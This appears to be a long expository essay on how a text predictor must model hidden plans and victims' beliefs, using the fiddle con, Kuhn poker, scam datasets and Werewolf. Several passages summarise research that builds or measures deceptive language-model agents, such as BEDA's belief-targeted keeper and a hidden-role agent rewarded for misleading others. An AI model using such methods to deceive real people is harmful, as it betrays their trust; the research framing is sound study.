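The fiddle game is a smaller con in which the victim again believes he is getting the better of someone. In Papers Past's *An Adroit Sell*, a New Zealand newspaper story from 1870, a gentleman leaves his violin with a clothes dealer while he runs errands. A stranger who says he leads an orchestra tries the violin and offers up to a hundred pounds for it. He suggests that the dealer keep the offer quiet, because the owner may not know the violin's value. The dealer buys it for fifty pounds, the stranger never comes back, and a friend in the trade values it at 25 shillings, a fortieth of the price. Futility Closet's *Fiddle-De-Dee* (2010) reprints a version from 1900 in which the stranger gives the dealer fifty francs in advance for making the owner an offer, another payment that makes sense only as part of the plan.

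In the best-known version, the victim owns a restaurant. The dialogue and dollar amounts below are invented. The violin is worth $50, and the two con artists are partners.

| Line | The facts and the shared plan | What the owner believes | What the owner thinks the diner doesn't know | What the con artists expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diner, after his meal: "I've left my wallet at home. Keep my violin until I'm back." | He has his wallet. The violin has to stay behind | The diner is honest and will come back to pay | Nothing yet | The owner will agree |
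| The accomplice, at the counter: "I'd give $5,000 for that." | He will never buy it | The violin is worth thousands | That it is valuable and has a buyer | The owner will want a share |
| The owner: "Leave me your card. I'll speak to him." | The number on the card is useless | He can resell the violin | The same | He won't pass on the offer |
| The diner, returning: "Here's what I owe you." | He knows about the offer | The diner has come only to pay | That anyone has asked about the violin | The owner will try to buy it |
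| The owner: "My nephew wants to learn. Would you take $300?" | There is no nephew. The plan needs the owner to suggest the sale | He is fooling the diner | Why he really wants it | He will pay more |
| The diner: "It was my grandfather's." | He bought it last week and wants to sell it | The diner needs persuading | The same | A higher offer |

In the fifth line, the owner tries to deceive the diner, who is himself deceiving the owner. The owner intends the diner to believe that he wants the violin for his nephew, which is a second-order intention. The diner isn't fooled, but he has to act as if he were. The con artists intend the owner to believe that the diner doesn't know about the offer, which is a third-order intention.

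The owner correctly thinks the diner believes the violin is cheap, and the diner believes this because it is true.

### Three ways to continue the scene

Suppose the text so far ends with the diner coming back and paying. The table gives three predictors' probabilities for what happens next, again with invented numbers. Each probability is conditional on the events in the rows above it.

| What happens next | Misses the plan | Assumes the owner knows the plan | Tracks both |
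|---|---|---|---|
| The owner offers to buy the violin and doesn't mention the stranger | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| The diner hesitates, then sells for less than $1,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The owner rings the number on the card and can't reach the buyer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total log loss | 5.8 bits | 7.8 bits | 1.0 bit |

The first predictor treats the diner as a poor musician and the stranger as a real buyer. It predicts the owner's offer as well as any other predictor, because the owner makes the same mistake. But it predicts the con artists badly, since a musician might well refuse to sell his grandfather's violin and a real buyer would answer the telephone.

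The second predictor models the plan correctly but treats the owner as if he knew about it too. It therefore predicts that he will hand back the violin or call the police. When he makes an offer anyway, it predicts the diner's reply well, but it then fails again to predict that the owner will ring the number. This mistake leads to worse predictions than missing the con altogether.

Even the best of the three assigns the owner's offer a probability of only 0.6, because the owner may be honest. If he tells the diner about the stranger, the con fails, as the storytelling wiki TV Tropes points out. A predictor that has not inferred the plan would then predict that the diner will be delighted and ask for the card, while one that has inferred it would predict that he will thank the owner, take his violin and leave.

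### Who is telling the story

A novel might describe the two men planning the con in its first chapter. The predictor then doesn't have to infer the plan, but it still has the difficult task of treating the owner as unaware of it for the next fifty pages. Some language models may do this poorly because they are biased towards giving characters the beliefs of an all-knowing observer.

Given only the transcript, the predictor has to infer the plan. Suppose that in such texts, one in twenty diners who leave a violin is a con artist, and that a stranger then offers a fortune for it with probability 0.9 if the diner is a con artist and 0.001 if he isn't. The offer raises the probability of a con from 5% to about 98%. The owner has heard the same dialogue and hasn't drawn the conclusion, perhaps because he has never heard of the trick or because he is thinking about the profit. A predictor must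 therefore be able to infer something from the dialogue without assuming that a person in it has made the same inference.

Other clues may reach the reader but not the victim. The newspaper story reveals that the two men are partners only when the dealer realises it at the end, but its headline calls the affair a "sell", which was slang for a hoax.

If the owner tells the story himself afterwards, he knows how it ended, and he also has something to hide. Maurer reports that con men and police officials agreed that about 90% of victims never complained to the police. To prosecute, a victim would practically have to admit that he had meant to cheat someone, and those who testified often did so untruthfully. A predictor should expect the owner to tell the police about the stranger's offer in detail. He will probably leave out the nephew, or he may say that he bought the violin to help a poor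 man. That would be a new deception, this time of the police, and predicting it requires guessing what they already know.

Victims' reports are still useful for recognising a con in progress. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes a classifier trained first on a large collection of such reports and then on customer-service conversations. It learns the kinds of scam from the reports, but the first turns of a live conversation may contain only greetings and identity checks. Its designers therefore trained it to assess the conversation at every turn but withhold judgement until the customer says something that points to a particular scam.

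### Remembering what the victim has heard

The diner's partner told the owner about the $5,000, so the diner must not mention that figure. He also has to remember that he claimed to have left his wallet at home. In *Increased Vigilance in Monitoring Others’ Mental States During Deception*, Duran and Dale (2012) tested whether people keep track of such details while lying, even without being told to.

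Duran and Dale had participants play a short version of Twenty Questions. The participant saw an apple or an alarm clock, and a partner asked yes-or-no questions to guess which it was. The partner was always a recording, but 48 of the 104 participants in the first experiment believed he was real. Participants received on-screen instructions to answer the first three questions truthfully and to lie on a later one, when the lie could contradict what the partner had reason to believe. Lying took 345 milliseconds longer than telling the truth for participants who thought the partner was a recording, and 622 milliseconds longer for those who thought he was real. Duran and Dale attribute the extra time to keeping track of the partner's beliefs.

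In the second experiment, participants had to lie early on, for example by saying that the alarm clock was not easy to pick up. Two questions later, the partner asked something related, such as whether the clock could be moved, and participants could answer as they liked. Of the 80 who believed the partner was real, only 41 kept up the lie. Those who contradicted themselves also answered slowly, so they may have noticed the contradiction and let it stand. They had much less to lose by doing so than a con artist would.

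A predictor that gave every deceiver a 0.99 probability of answering consistently would lose an average of 3.2 bits per answer on these players, compared with one bit for a predictor that gave the two answers equal probability. The people who believed in the partner were not a random group, so their slower lies may partly reflect some other difference between them and the sceptics.

### Choosing what to say from what the victim knows

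A deceiver who keeps such a record can use it to choose the next line. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a system for language models. One of its tests is a game in which a burglar wants a valuable object and the keeper of the house tries to make him open the wrong container. Both know some facts, such as who opened which container and when, but each also knows things the other doesn't.

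The researchers give the system a list of statements about the situation. At each turn, a small neural network reads the dialogue and estimates which of them are true and which of them the burglar knows. The keeper's language model then builds its next line around a statement *E* that meets two conditions:

P(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P(burglar doesn't know E) ≥ 1 − ε

Both probabilities are the keeper's, and ε is a small margin of error. The keeper must be nearly certain that the statement is true and that the burglar doesn't know it. In one example, the burglar accidentally reveals he knows that a friend of his opened a plastic box three hours earlier. The network adds this to its estimate of what he knows, and the keeper's next line reflects it.

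Li and colleagues trained the network on 400 examples and tested it in 150 new situations, where its estimates were 89% accurate. They compared the full system with the same language model alone and with a version that received randomly chosen beliefs. The table shows how often the burglar chose the wrong container for three of the seven models they tested.

| Model playing the keeper | Alone | With random beliefs | With estimated beliefs |
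|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 36.3% | 41.3% | 46.1% |

Averaged over all seven models, estimated beliefs raised the success rate by about 11 points, and random beliefs raised it by about two. The improvement therefore comes mostly from correctly estimating what the burglar knows. In a negotiation game where the players' interests partly coincided, the network's estimates were only 74% accurate.

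The two conditions don't define deception, because an honest friend passing on news meets them too. The keeper's instructions supply the intention to mislead. The statements the system selects are supposed to be true, so in principle the keeper is choosing material for a palter, although the language model can add lies of its own. Li and colleagues also wrote the list of statements in advance. In an ordinary text, a predictor would have to work out which facts might matter. In the restaurant example, it would have to work out that the existence of a nephew is one of them.

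A system that deceives more successfully is also not necessarily better at predicting people, who often let their contradictions stand.

### Scoring a con by where the victim ends up

Counting false statements is a poor way to measure a con, since many of the lines are true or harmless. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose measuring how far the listener moves from the truth. They call the result belief misalignment:

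misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

Here φ is a list of statements, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about them are b₀ before the deceiver speaks and bₙ after the deceiver's *n* utterances. The double bars mean the sum of the differences across all the statements. In an invented example, "the violin is valuable" and "a buyer is waiting" are both false. If the restaurant owner gives each a probability of 0.1 at the start and 0.9 at the end, the distance between his beliefs and the truth grows from 0.2 to 1.8. The con artists speak four times in the table above, so the score is 1.6/4, or 0.4 per utterance.

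Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four situations, including a house sale and an appeal for charity. The listener's instructions gave it no reason to suspect its partner, and a language model estimated what the listener believed. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings. The next best measure, how much the listener's beliefs change in either direction, reached 0.74, and with only 60 dialogues, chance could easily explain that gap. Counting false statements reached 0.61, and asking a language model to rate each utterance reached 0.58.

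The measure handles true but misleading statements well, because the score doesn't depend on how the false belief arose. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a deceiver from someone who misleads by accident. It also scores failed lies too low. The owner's story about his nephew would score close to zero because the diner doesn't believe it, although the owner is plainly trying to deceive him. The result also depends on which facts are on the list. In a romance scam, hundreds of friendly messages may not affect the score if the list covers only money and leaves out whether the sender is sincere.

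### Predicting real scams

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset for this purpose, drawn from 177,989 reports that victims submitted to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, between February 2024 and November 2025. Most didn't describe a real exchange. Language models picked out those that did, which left 11,573 scams of 20 kinds, and divided each into first contact, engagement and a final stage in which the scammer asks for money or information. The models also labelled each of the scammer's actions with the psychological techniques behind it, such as urgency or fear.

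Sun and colleagues set two tasks. In the first, a model reads the conversation so far and estimates whether the scammer's next turn will begin the final stage. In the second, it predicts what the scammer will do next. Classifiers trained on the dataset did substantially better on the first task than large language models given only instructions. Even strong language models were only moderately successful on the second. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models recognise signs of a scam but have trouble following how it develops.

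These conversations come from victims' memories, and a language model supplied some of the wording. The researchers also removed any action that had no psychological technique attached to it. In their example, they removed a message containing a link but kept a threat to suspend the victim's bank account. This makes the data tidier than a real scam, in which harmless turns matter because they build trust. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), most of a "romance-baiting" scam is friendly conversation with no outward sign of bad intent.

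In *Making Sense of Scams*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2026) analysed the actual messages from 83 romance scams, which averaged 638 messages each. In the 47 conversations that were long enough, they examined the 40 exchanges before the scammer first made a financial request. The scammer's and victim's wording and grammar stayed about as similar throughout. The similarity in meaning held steady for the first 30 exchanges, then fell over the last ten. In one conversation, the scammer suddenly sent a long account of military leave forms and United Nations approvals, and the victim replied only that everything "sounds very positive".

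The fall might help a predictor notice that a request is coming, but it is a surface cue. An honest soldier explaining real paperwork could cause the same fall, and this part of the study had no honest conversations for comparison. In a second part, thirty people judged ten scams and ten similar harmless dialogues. Their F1 score, which combines the share of their accusations that were right with the share of scams they caught, was 0.61 without help. It was 0.63 when the screen highlighted suspicious words, and 0.82 when it showed all the similarity scores with a hint about how to read them.

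None of this shows what the scammer thinks the victim believes. *Victim as a Service* (2025) provides some evidence on that by describing a computer system that poses as a victim and talks to real scammers. The scammers appealed to trust and kindness in 68% of conversations, and those who asked to move to another platform typically did so after only 24 messages. One complained about having met scammers, apparently to seem less like a scammer.

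They also checked whether the victim was genuine. Some asked, "Are you real?", and in 20% of conversations the scammer requested a selfie, which the system could answer with a synthetic picture. As in the restaurant, each side was deceiving the other. A scammer who suspects this has reason to stop building trust and start testing the supposed victim, so a predictor that tracked only the scammer's plan to get the money would not predict this change.

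## Continuing a game with bluffing

In a con artist's dialogue, the predictor has to work out which hidden facts matter. A card game's rules specify them, so a game with bluffing can test whether predicting deception requires taking the victim's beliefs into account. In one very small game, this depends on whether the bluffer adapts to the opponent.

### Three cards and one bet

The mathematician Harold Kuhn described this game, now called Kuhn poker, in 1950. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose Rosa and Theo each put one chip in the pot and take a card, leaving the third card face down. Rosa acts first. She can bet one more chip or pass without betting (check). If she bets, Theo can match her chip (call) or give up the pot (fold). If she checks, he can check too or bet one chip. If he bets, she must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

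A bet with the jack is a bluff, because the jack loses to both other cards and Rosa can win only if Theo folds. In one equilibrium, she always bets a king, bets a jack one time in three and never bets a queen. When she bets, Theo always calls with a king, never calls with a jack, and calls with a queen one time in three.

Theo cannot exploit her bluffing rate of one in three. When he holds the queen and she bets, she has the king three times as often as the jack. If he calls, he wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, an average loss of one chip. If he folds, he also loses one chip.

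An observer who sees no cards should expect Rosa to bet with probability (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 4/9. The average log loss is then 0.99 bits, nearly as bad as for a coin toss. An observer who knows her card does much better:

| Rosa's card | Probability that she bets | Average log loss if the card is known |
|---|---|---|
| King | 1 | 0 bits |
| Queen | 0 | 0 bits |
| Jack | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |

The three cards are equally likely, so a predictor that knows Rosa's card has an average loss of 0.31 bits, about 0.69 less than one that doesn't. Knowing Theo's beliefs as well would not reduce the loss further, because Rosa bluffs at the same rate whether he is trusting or suspicious. The remaining 0.31 bits come from her randomising.

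The predictor does need to know which rule she follows, because the first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies in this game. She can bet the jack with any probability from 0 to 1/3, provided she bets the king three times as often. If that probability is 0, she never bets at all.

### A bluff that depends on the opponent

Now suppose that Theo departs from equilibrium and calls with a queen with probability *c*. Rosa has the jack, so he is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. If she checks, and folds if he bets, she loses one chip. If she bets, she loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, she loses two with probability *c* and wins one with probability 1 − *c*. Her expected result from betting is therefore

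½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2*c* + 1 − *c*) = −1 + (1 − 3*c*)/2

This is better than −1 only if *c* is below 1/3. If Theo calls with one queen in ten, she loses 0.65 chips on average by betting the jack, so she should always bet it. If he calls with half his queens, she loses 1.25 chips on average, so she should never bet it. At exactly 1/3, betting and checking are equally good.

Rosa can't see *c*, so she acts on her estimate of it, and the predictor has to track that estimate. A predictor that knows she holds the jack but expects a bluff one time in three loses 1.58 bits when she bets because she thinks Theo folds too often, and 0.58 bits when she checks because she thinks he calls too often. A predictor that also knew her estimate would lose almost nothing if she reliably chose the better option given that estimate. Theo's real calling rate matters only for predicting his reply.

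The predictor can often reconstruct Rosa's estimate from earlier hands, but it must use only what she saw. If Theo folded when she bet a jack, she knows he had the queen, because he would have called with the king. If he folded when she bet a king, he could have had the jack or the queen. A narrator who reveals that it was the queen gives the reader evidence that Rosa lacks.

Rosa can estimate how often Theo folds by counting his folds, without modelling what he believes. The two methods lead to different choices when his beliefs change before his record does. If Rosa bets every king and bluffs with a fraction *b* of her jacks, Theo gains by calling with a queen only if *b* is above 1/3. Suppose he has folded his last ten queens, but in the latest hand he called with a king and saw that she had bet a jack. If she only counts his folds, she should bluff again. If she considers what he has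 just learned, she may expect him to start calling with queens, and so may stop bluffing for a while.

A predictor can forecast the bets of a player who bluffs by a fixed rule from the private card alone, without modelling an intention. The card isn't enough when the bluff depends on the opponent, because the same player with the same card will bet against one person and check against another.

### Whether an equilibrium bluff deceives anyone

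At equilibrium, Theo knows exactly how often Rosa bluffs. When she bluffs with a jack and he folds a queen, he thinks there is a 3/4 chance that she has the king, which is correct given what he knows. It is therefore hard to say which false belief she has caused. *The Moral Poker Face* nevertheless calls bluffing a type of deception. It also argues that people in everyday life lack poker players' knowledge that bluffing is part of the game.

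The economist Joel Sobel gives more exact definitions in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). He calls a message a lie if it has an accepted meaning that excludes what the sender knows to be true, whatever the sender's intention or the audience's reaction. A bet has no accepted meaning about the bettor's cards, so a bluff isn't a lie.

Deception does depend on the audience. A message *m* is deceptive if some other message *n* would have left the audience closer to the truth, in this sense:

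μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here μ(· | m) stands for the audience's beliefs after hearing *m*, and ρ stands for beliefs that give the truth zero probability. *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and the audience must still consider the truth possible after hearing *n*. The beliefs that *m* produces are those that *n* would have produced, mixed with false ones.

Suppose Rosa has the jack and Theo has the queen. If she checks, he knows she has the jack, because she would have bet a king. If she bets, he gives the jack a probability of only 1/4. The bet is therefore deceptive, with *p* equal to 1/4, even though Theo reasons perfectly. Sobel finds that such deception is typical of equilibria in which an informed player randomises and the players' interests are directly opposed.

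If Theo has the king, however, he can infer from the same bet that Rosa has the jack, because she never bets a queen. Compared with checking, bluffing gains her one chip on average against a queen and loses her one against a king. She doesn't know which card he has, so she can't know whether she is misleading him or informing him.

Sobel's definition depends on the beliefs that an act produces, while the intentional account also depends on why someone chose the act. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes bluffs by poker programs as a by-product of optimal play rather than psychological manipulation. As with the broken-wing display, knowing the program's rule is enough to predict its next move. If Rosa bets because she expects Theo to think she holds a king, she has a second-order intention under any account.

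### Negotiators who expect to hear false limits

People also bluff in words. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), a house seller tells a buyer that 90,000 is absolutely the lowest acceptable price, knowing that a lower one would be acceptable. This is a lie by standard definitions.

Thomas Carson doubts that a false statement in a negotiation is always a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of two "hardened" negotiators who routinely misstate their intentions and don't object when others do the same. Each knows that the other is like this, and knows that the other knows. Carson thinks a liar must at least implicitly guarantee that a statement is true, which these negotiators don't do. Roy Sorensen disagrees and counts a negotiator's false statement as a bald-faced lie when it helps buyer and seller to coordinate. On Sobel's definitions, a claim that the audience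 fully expects and discounts is a lie but doesn't deceive. He gives inflated letters of recommendation as another example, and notes that people sometimes call such claims "puffery".

Suppose that sellers in some town always state a limit 10,000 above their real one. A local buyer who hears "90,000" understands 80,000 and offers 82,000. A predictor that took the stated limit literally would forecast that the seller will refuse, but one trained on the local custom would forecast that she will accept or ask for a little more. The custom works as a code, and the predictor can learn it without modelling an attempt to deceive.

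The code stops working when a buyer arrives from elsewhere and believes the figure. If the seller notices this, she has reason to hold out for the full 90,000. Local buyers can also be misled if the exaggeration varies, because they know the stated limit is too high but not by how much. In both cases, the predictor again needs to know what the seller thinks the buyer believes.

### Programs that reason about hidden cards

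Early poker programs such as Loki, from 1998, combined betting rules written by people with some modelling of opponents. Most of the later progress came from approximating equilibrium. In counterfactual regret minimization, a method from 2007, a program repeatedly plays against itself, works out how much better each alternative would have done, and plays the better ones more often. Its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. In 2015, researchers used this approach to solve, for practical purposes, two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A program called Libratus then beat top professionals at the harder no-limit form. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours of computation.

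Programs of this type work with ranges. A range gives the probability of each hand a player might hold, given the betting so far. Theo's estimate of 3/4 for the king and 1/4 for the jack is a range of only two hands. A program also has to account for its own range, because its bets reveal something about its cards to anyone who knows its strategy. So in a way it takes an opponent's beliefs into account, but they are the beliefs an ideal opponent would have, no matter who is actually playing.

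Playing this way is safe, but it doesn't take full advantage of someone who folds too much. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) describes a second line of research that does. In 2005, Finnegan Southey and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer what type of opponent a program was facing, so that it could depart from equilibrium to exploit that opponent. Later work studied how to limit the risk of departing from equilibrium. For example, if Rosa bluffs with every jack because Theo has been folding, he can punish her by calling with every queen.

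### Language models at the table

Poker results for language models are usually reported in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that approximates equilibrium. They put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 bb/100. All 14 models lost. GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100, about twice what it would have lost by folding every hand, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16.

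Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. Even GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time. But Provost and colleagues also found the models seemed to reason about one hand at a time, without considering the range of cards that they or their opponents might hold. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so a second raise revealed that it had one. The program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the scores don't measure how much more the models might lose to a program that did.

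In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested newer models against the same program, with and without advice written by expert players. At each decision, their system identified the situation and gave the model only the relevant advice.

| Model | Unaided | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 bb/100 | −5.7 bb/100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 bb/100 | −8.7 bb/100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 bb/100 | −8.0 bb/100 |

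Li and colleagues think the models already have the relevant poker knowledge but have trouble choosing the concept that should settle a given decision. Some of the advice also supplies part of the reasoning about hidden cards. For example, an opponent who calls two bets and then checks probably doesn't have a very strong hand, because a player with one would have raised earlier.

Contests between models show more about how they treat different opponents. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest of nine models, most of which played poker well but struggled with bluffing.

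*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) followed with a much larger contest, in which ten models played about 180,000 hands each, in blocks of 100 against the same opponent. After every hand, both players' cards were added to a history that the models could read, even if somebody had folded. The models were told to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 bb/100, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9 bb/100.

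Some models had habits that opponents could exploit. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.2 folded only 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 44%, so a raise with a weak hand was far more likely to work against Gemini. Grok 4 came third overall despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because it won very heavily against some of them. It may have adapted to those opponents or simply played better than they did. The totals can't separate these explanations because the models always had the history.

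Singla and colleagues tried to score bluffing and opponent reading directly, in 1,000 hands among seven models. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1, but that score is based on only six bluffs, four of which worked. A language model judged a bluff intentional if the player's written reasoning showed awareness of having a weak hand. A player could meet that standard without considering the opponent's beliefs.

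The opponent-reading score comes closer to what a predictor needs. It gives equal weight to how differently a model acts against different opponents and how specific its reasoning about them is. Grok 4 again scored highest, with only 0.46. Singla and colleagues say a score of 0.5 means that a model either plays the same way against everyone or makes only generic remarks about its opponents.

A model's reasoning may not be enough to predict its bets, either. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* identifies a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models reason towards one action and then take another.

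Models also have trouble randomising. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them on matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two sides. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The models had access to a randomising device but didn't always use it. Against four of them, an opponent who knew their tendencies could have gained an estimated 4 to 14% over the equilibrium payoff. Two others showed no clear weakness.

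Poor randomising makes a player easier to predict. If Rosa always bet her kings and never her jacks or queens, an observer who knew her card would know whether she was going to bet. Theo would also soon learn to fold whenever she bet.

### Exploiting a player who reasons less deeply

Suppose Theo estimates Rosa's bluffing rate from the cards he has seen and assumes it is fixed. Rosa reasons one step deeper and knows he does this. For a while she bets only her kings. When his estimate falls below 1/3, he starts folding every queen, and she starts betting every jack. She now loses half a chip on average with each jack instead of a whole one.

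Whenever Theo calls with a king, he may see one of these jacks. His estimate eventually rises above 1/3, and he begins calling with every queen. Rosa then goes back to betting only kings, which now earn 1.5 chips on average instead of the one they earned while he was folding. His estimate may summarize the past fairly, but it is always out of date because her bluffing depends on what he currently believes about her.

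*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains why more data doesn't solve this problem. In its framework, the simplest players only react to what others do. A player one step up infers what an opponent wants, but assumes the opponent is one of these simple players. A player at the next step can also model what the opponent believes and choose moves to change those beliefs. Each player can represent only opponents who reason less deeply. To represent a deeper one, Theo would need a model of someone whose model of him includes the model he is trying to build.

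Theo can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues give the shallower player a way to check whether an opponent's moves fit the expected pattern. Theo might see that the jacks come in runs that start soon after he begins folding. He could then stop relying on his model of Rosa and play defensively, even if he can't explain what she is doing. A defensive player might quit a game that still seems worth playing, which makes manipulation less profitable. In simulations of a bargaining game and a game of pure conflict, this mechanism reduced exploitation and made the outcomes more equal.

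These simulated victims can't represent the possibility that an opponent is manipulating them, whereas anyone who plays poker knows about bluffing. Theo also has a simpler defence, which is to call with a queen exactly one time in three. Rosa's jacks then lose one chip on average whether she bets them or not, however deeply she reasons. People usually reason only one or two steps, so a rule like this can protect them from an opponent they couldn't outthink.

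To predict Rosa, a predictor has to represent her model of Theo's estimate of her cards. It can predict Theo from his estimate alone until he becomes suspicious. After that, his moves no longer follow from the estimate, and a predictor that still relied on it would expect him to keep folding queens when he may be about to leave the table.

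## Continuing a social deduction game transcript

Rosa had only one opponent to think about, but a player in a social deduction game has several other players to think about. Some players hide which side they are on, and the others try to find them by talking. The best-known game of this kind is Werewolf, also called Mafia. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses a typical seven-player version. Two players are werewolves, who know each other and attack someone every night. The other five are villagers, including a guard and a seer, who learns which side one player is on each night. Each day the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote. The player with the most votes dies, and the game reveals that player's role. The village wins when both werewolves are dead. The werewolves win when they make up at least half of the survivors.

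This gives a predictor several new things to follow. A werewolf has to deceive several people at once, and they don't all believe the same things. The two werewolves share their private knowledge, so one can back up the other's lie without conferring in public. Honest players come under suspicion and often defend themselves in the same words a werewolf would use, such as "I'm just a villager", much as honest and lying speakers alike say "It's fine" in the car sale. The players also talk constantly about who believes whom, so the transcript contains many explicit statements of belief, though some of those are lies too.

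### Counting the possible werewolves

There are 21 ways to choose two werewolves from seven players, and an observer who knows only the rules should consider them equally likely. An ordinary villager knows only their own role, which leaves 15 possible pairs. A seer who has found one innocent player has 10 pairs left, and a werewolf already knows the pair.

Some programs track these possibilities explicitly. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes one that plays Avalon, a related game in which hidden evil players sabotage the group's quests. The program stores probabilities for the players' roles in a factor graph, a network that links uncertain facts to the evidence about them. A language model provides initial estimates of these probabilities from the conversation.

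Suppose the players vote out Q on the first day, and his card shows that he was a werewolf. A villager now has five candidates for the other werewolf, each with a probability of 0.2. One of them, P, voted against Q, and she says this proves she is innocent.

Whether it does depends on how werewolves vote. If they never vote against a partner, P is cleared. But a werewolf whose partner is going to die anyway has good reason to join in. Suppose a werewolf votes against a doomed partner with probability 0.7, and a villager votes against him with probability 0.9. (These numbers and the other voting probabilities below are invented.) The probability that P is a werewolf is then

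0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.16

Her vote has barely helped her. The table shows how it would have affected her under other assumptions, and what would have happened if she had spared Q.

| How often werewolves vote against a doomed partner | P's probability if she voted against Q | P's probability if she spared him |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.71 |
| 70% of the time | 0.16 | 0.43 |
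| 90%, like villagers | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The other players' votes also matter. If four of the five candidates voted against Q and only R spared him, the middle assumption gives R a probability of 0.49 and the other four 0.13 each. R may be an honest player who wasn't convinced, but he will have trouble proving it.

### What P thinks the group believes

Now suppose the reader knows from the start that P and Q are both werewolves, perhaps because the transcript lists the roles at the top. The reader still can't predict P's vote from her role alone.

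If P thinks the others have already made up their minds about Q, she votes against him with probability 0.7. If she thinks her vote could save him, she votes against him with probability 0.1. A predictor that treats the two cases as equally common and can't tell them apart will always forecast 0.4, with an average loss of 0.97 bits. One that can work out what she thinks from the discussion has an average loss of 0.68 bits.

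P may misjudge the group. Suppose most of the villagers have privately decided against Q, but only one has said so, and P thinks Q can still be saved. A predictor that relies on the villagers' actual beliefs will forecast 0.7 instead of 0.1, which adds 1.15 bits to its expected loss. This is the same mistake as in the oil leak example, with a group in place of the buyer.

P also has to consider how the villagers think werewolves vote. If the villagers assume that werewolves always protect each other, voting against Q clears her completely and sparing him makes her the main suspect. If they assume that werewolves readily sacrifice a partner, she gains little by voting against him. So if villagers treat a certain vote as proof of innocence, werewolves have a reason to cast it, which makes it poor proof. Experienced players know this, so a predictor should expect a vote against Q to persuade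 beginners more than regulars, and should expect P to consider which kind of group she is in.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built this kind of reasoning into software agents. Their game borrows from the social deduction games Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us. The agents can't talk, so they can mislead each other only by how they move and shoot. Four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, a red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and a neutral green soldier cuts wood. Only the red soldier can see which side the others are on.

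The red agent estimates how each possible action would change another player's belief about its role:

ρ = π_true(a) / Σ_z [π_z(a) × P(z)]

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role *z* would take action *a*, and P(z) is red's estimate of the probability that the other player currently assigns to red having that role. For P's vote against Q, ρ is 0.7/0.86, or about 0.81, the factor that lowered her probability from 0.2 to 0.16. For sparing him, ρ is 2.14. During training, red received a bonus of −log ρ for each other player, so it earned more by acting in ways that misled them. If a player is already certain of red's role, ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero, because no action can change that player's mind.

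Training red with the bonus lowered the average probability that blue agents gave to the other players' true roles from 0.707 to 0.617. A blue agent that used only the number of players on each side would have averaged 0.659. These are geometric averages, equivalent to log losses of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60 bits respectively. The deceived agents therefore seem to have done worse than if they had seen nothing, although the margin of error on 0.617 is 0.08, wide enough to include 0.659.

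Red's results improved much less, with its average score rising from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10. Red agents didn't learn to deceive without the bonus, but green agents did, even though they had nothing to hide. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was imitating green, so green had to stop looking green to escape blue's hostility. Honest Werewolf players sometimes hide their roles for a similar reason.

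### One statement, several listeners

Suppose P accuses R after Q's death. A listener who trusts P will suspect R more, while a listener who is sure that P is the one remaining werewolf can rule R out. A predictor therefore can't forecast the next few speeches from a single estimate of what the group thinks.

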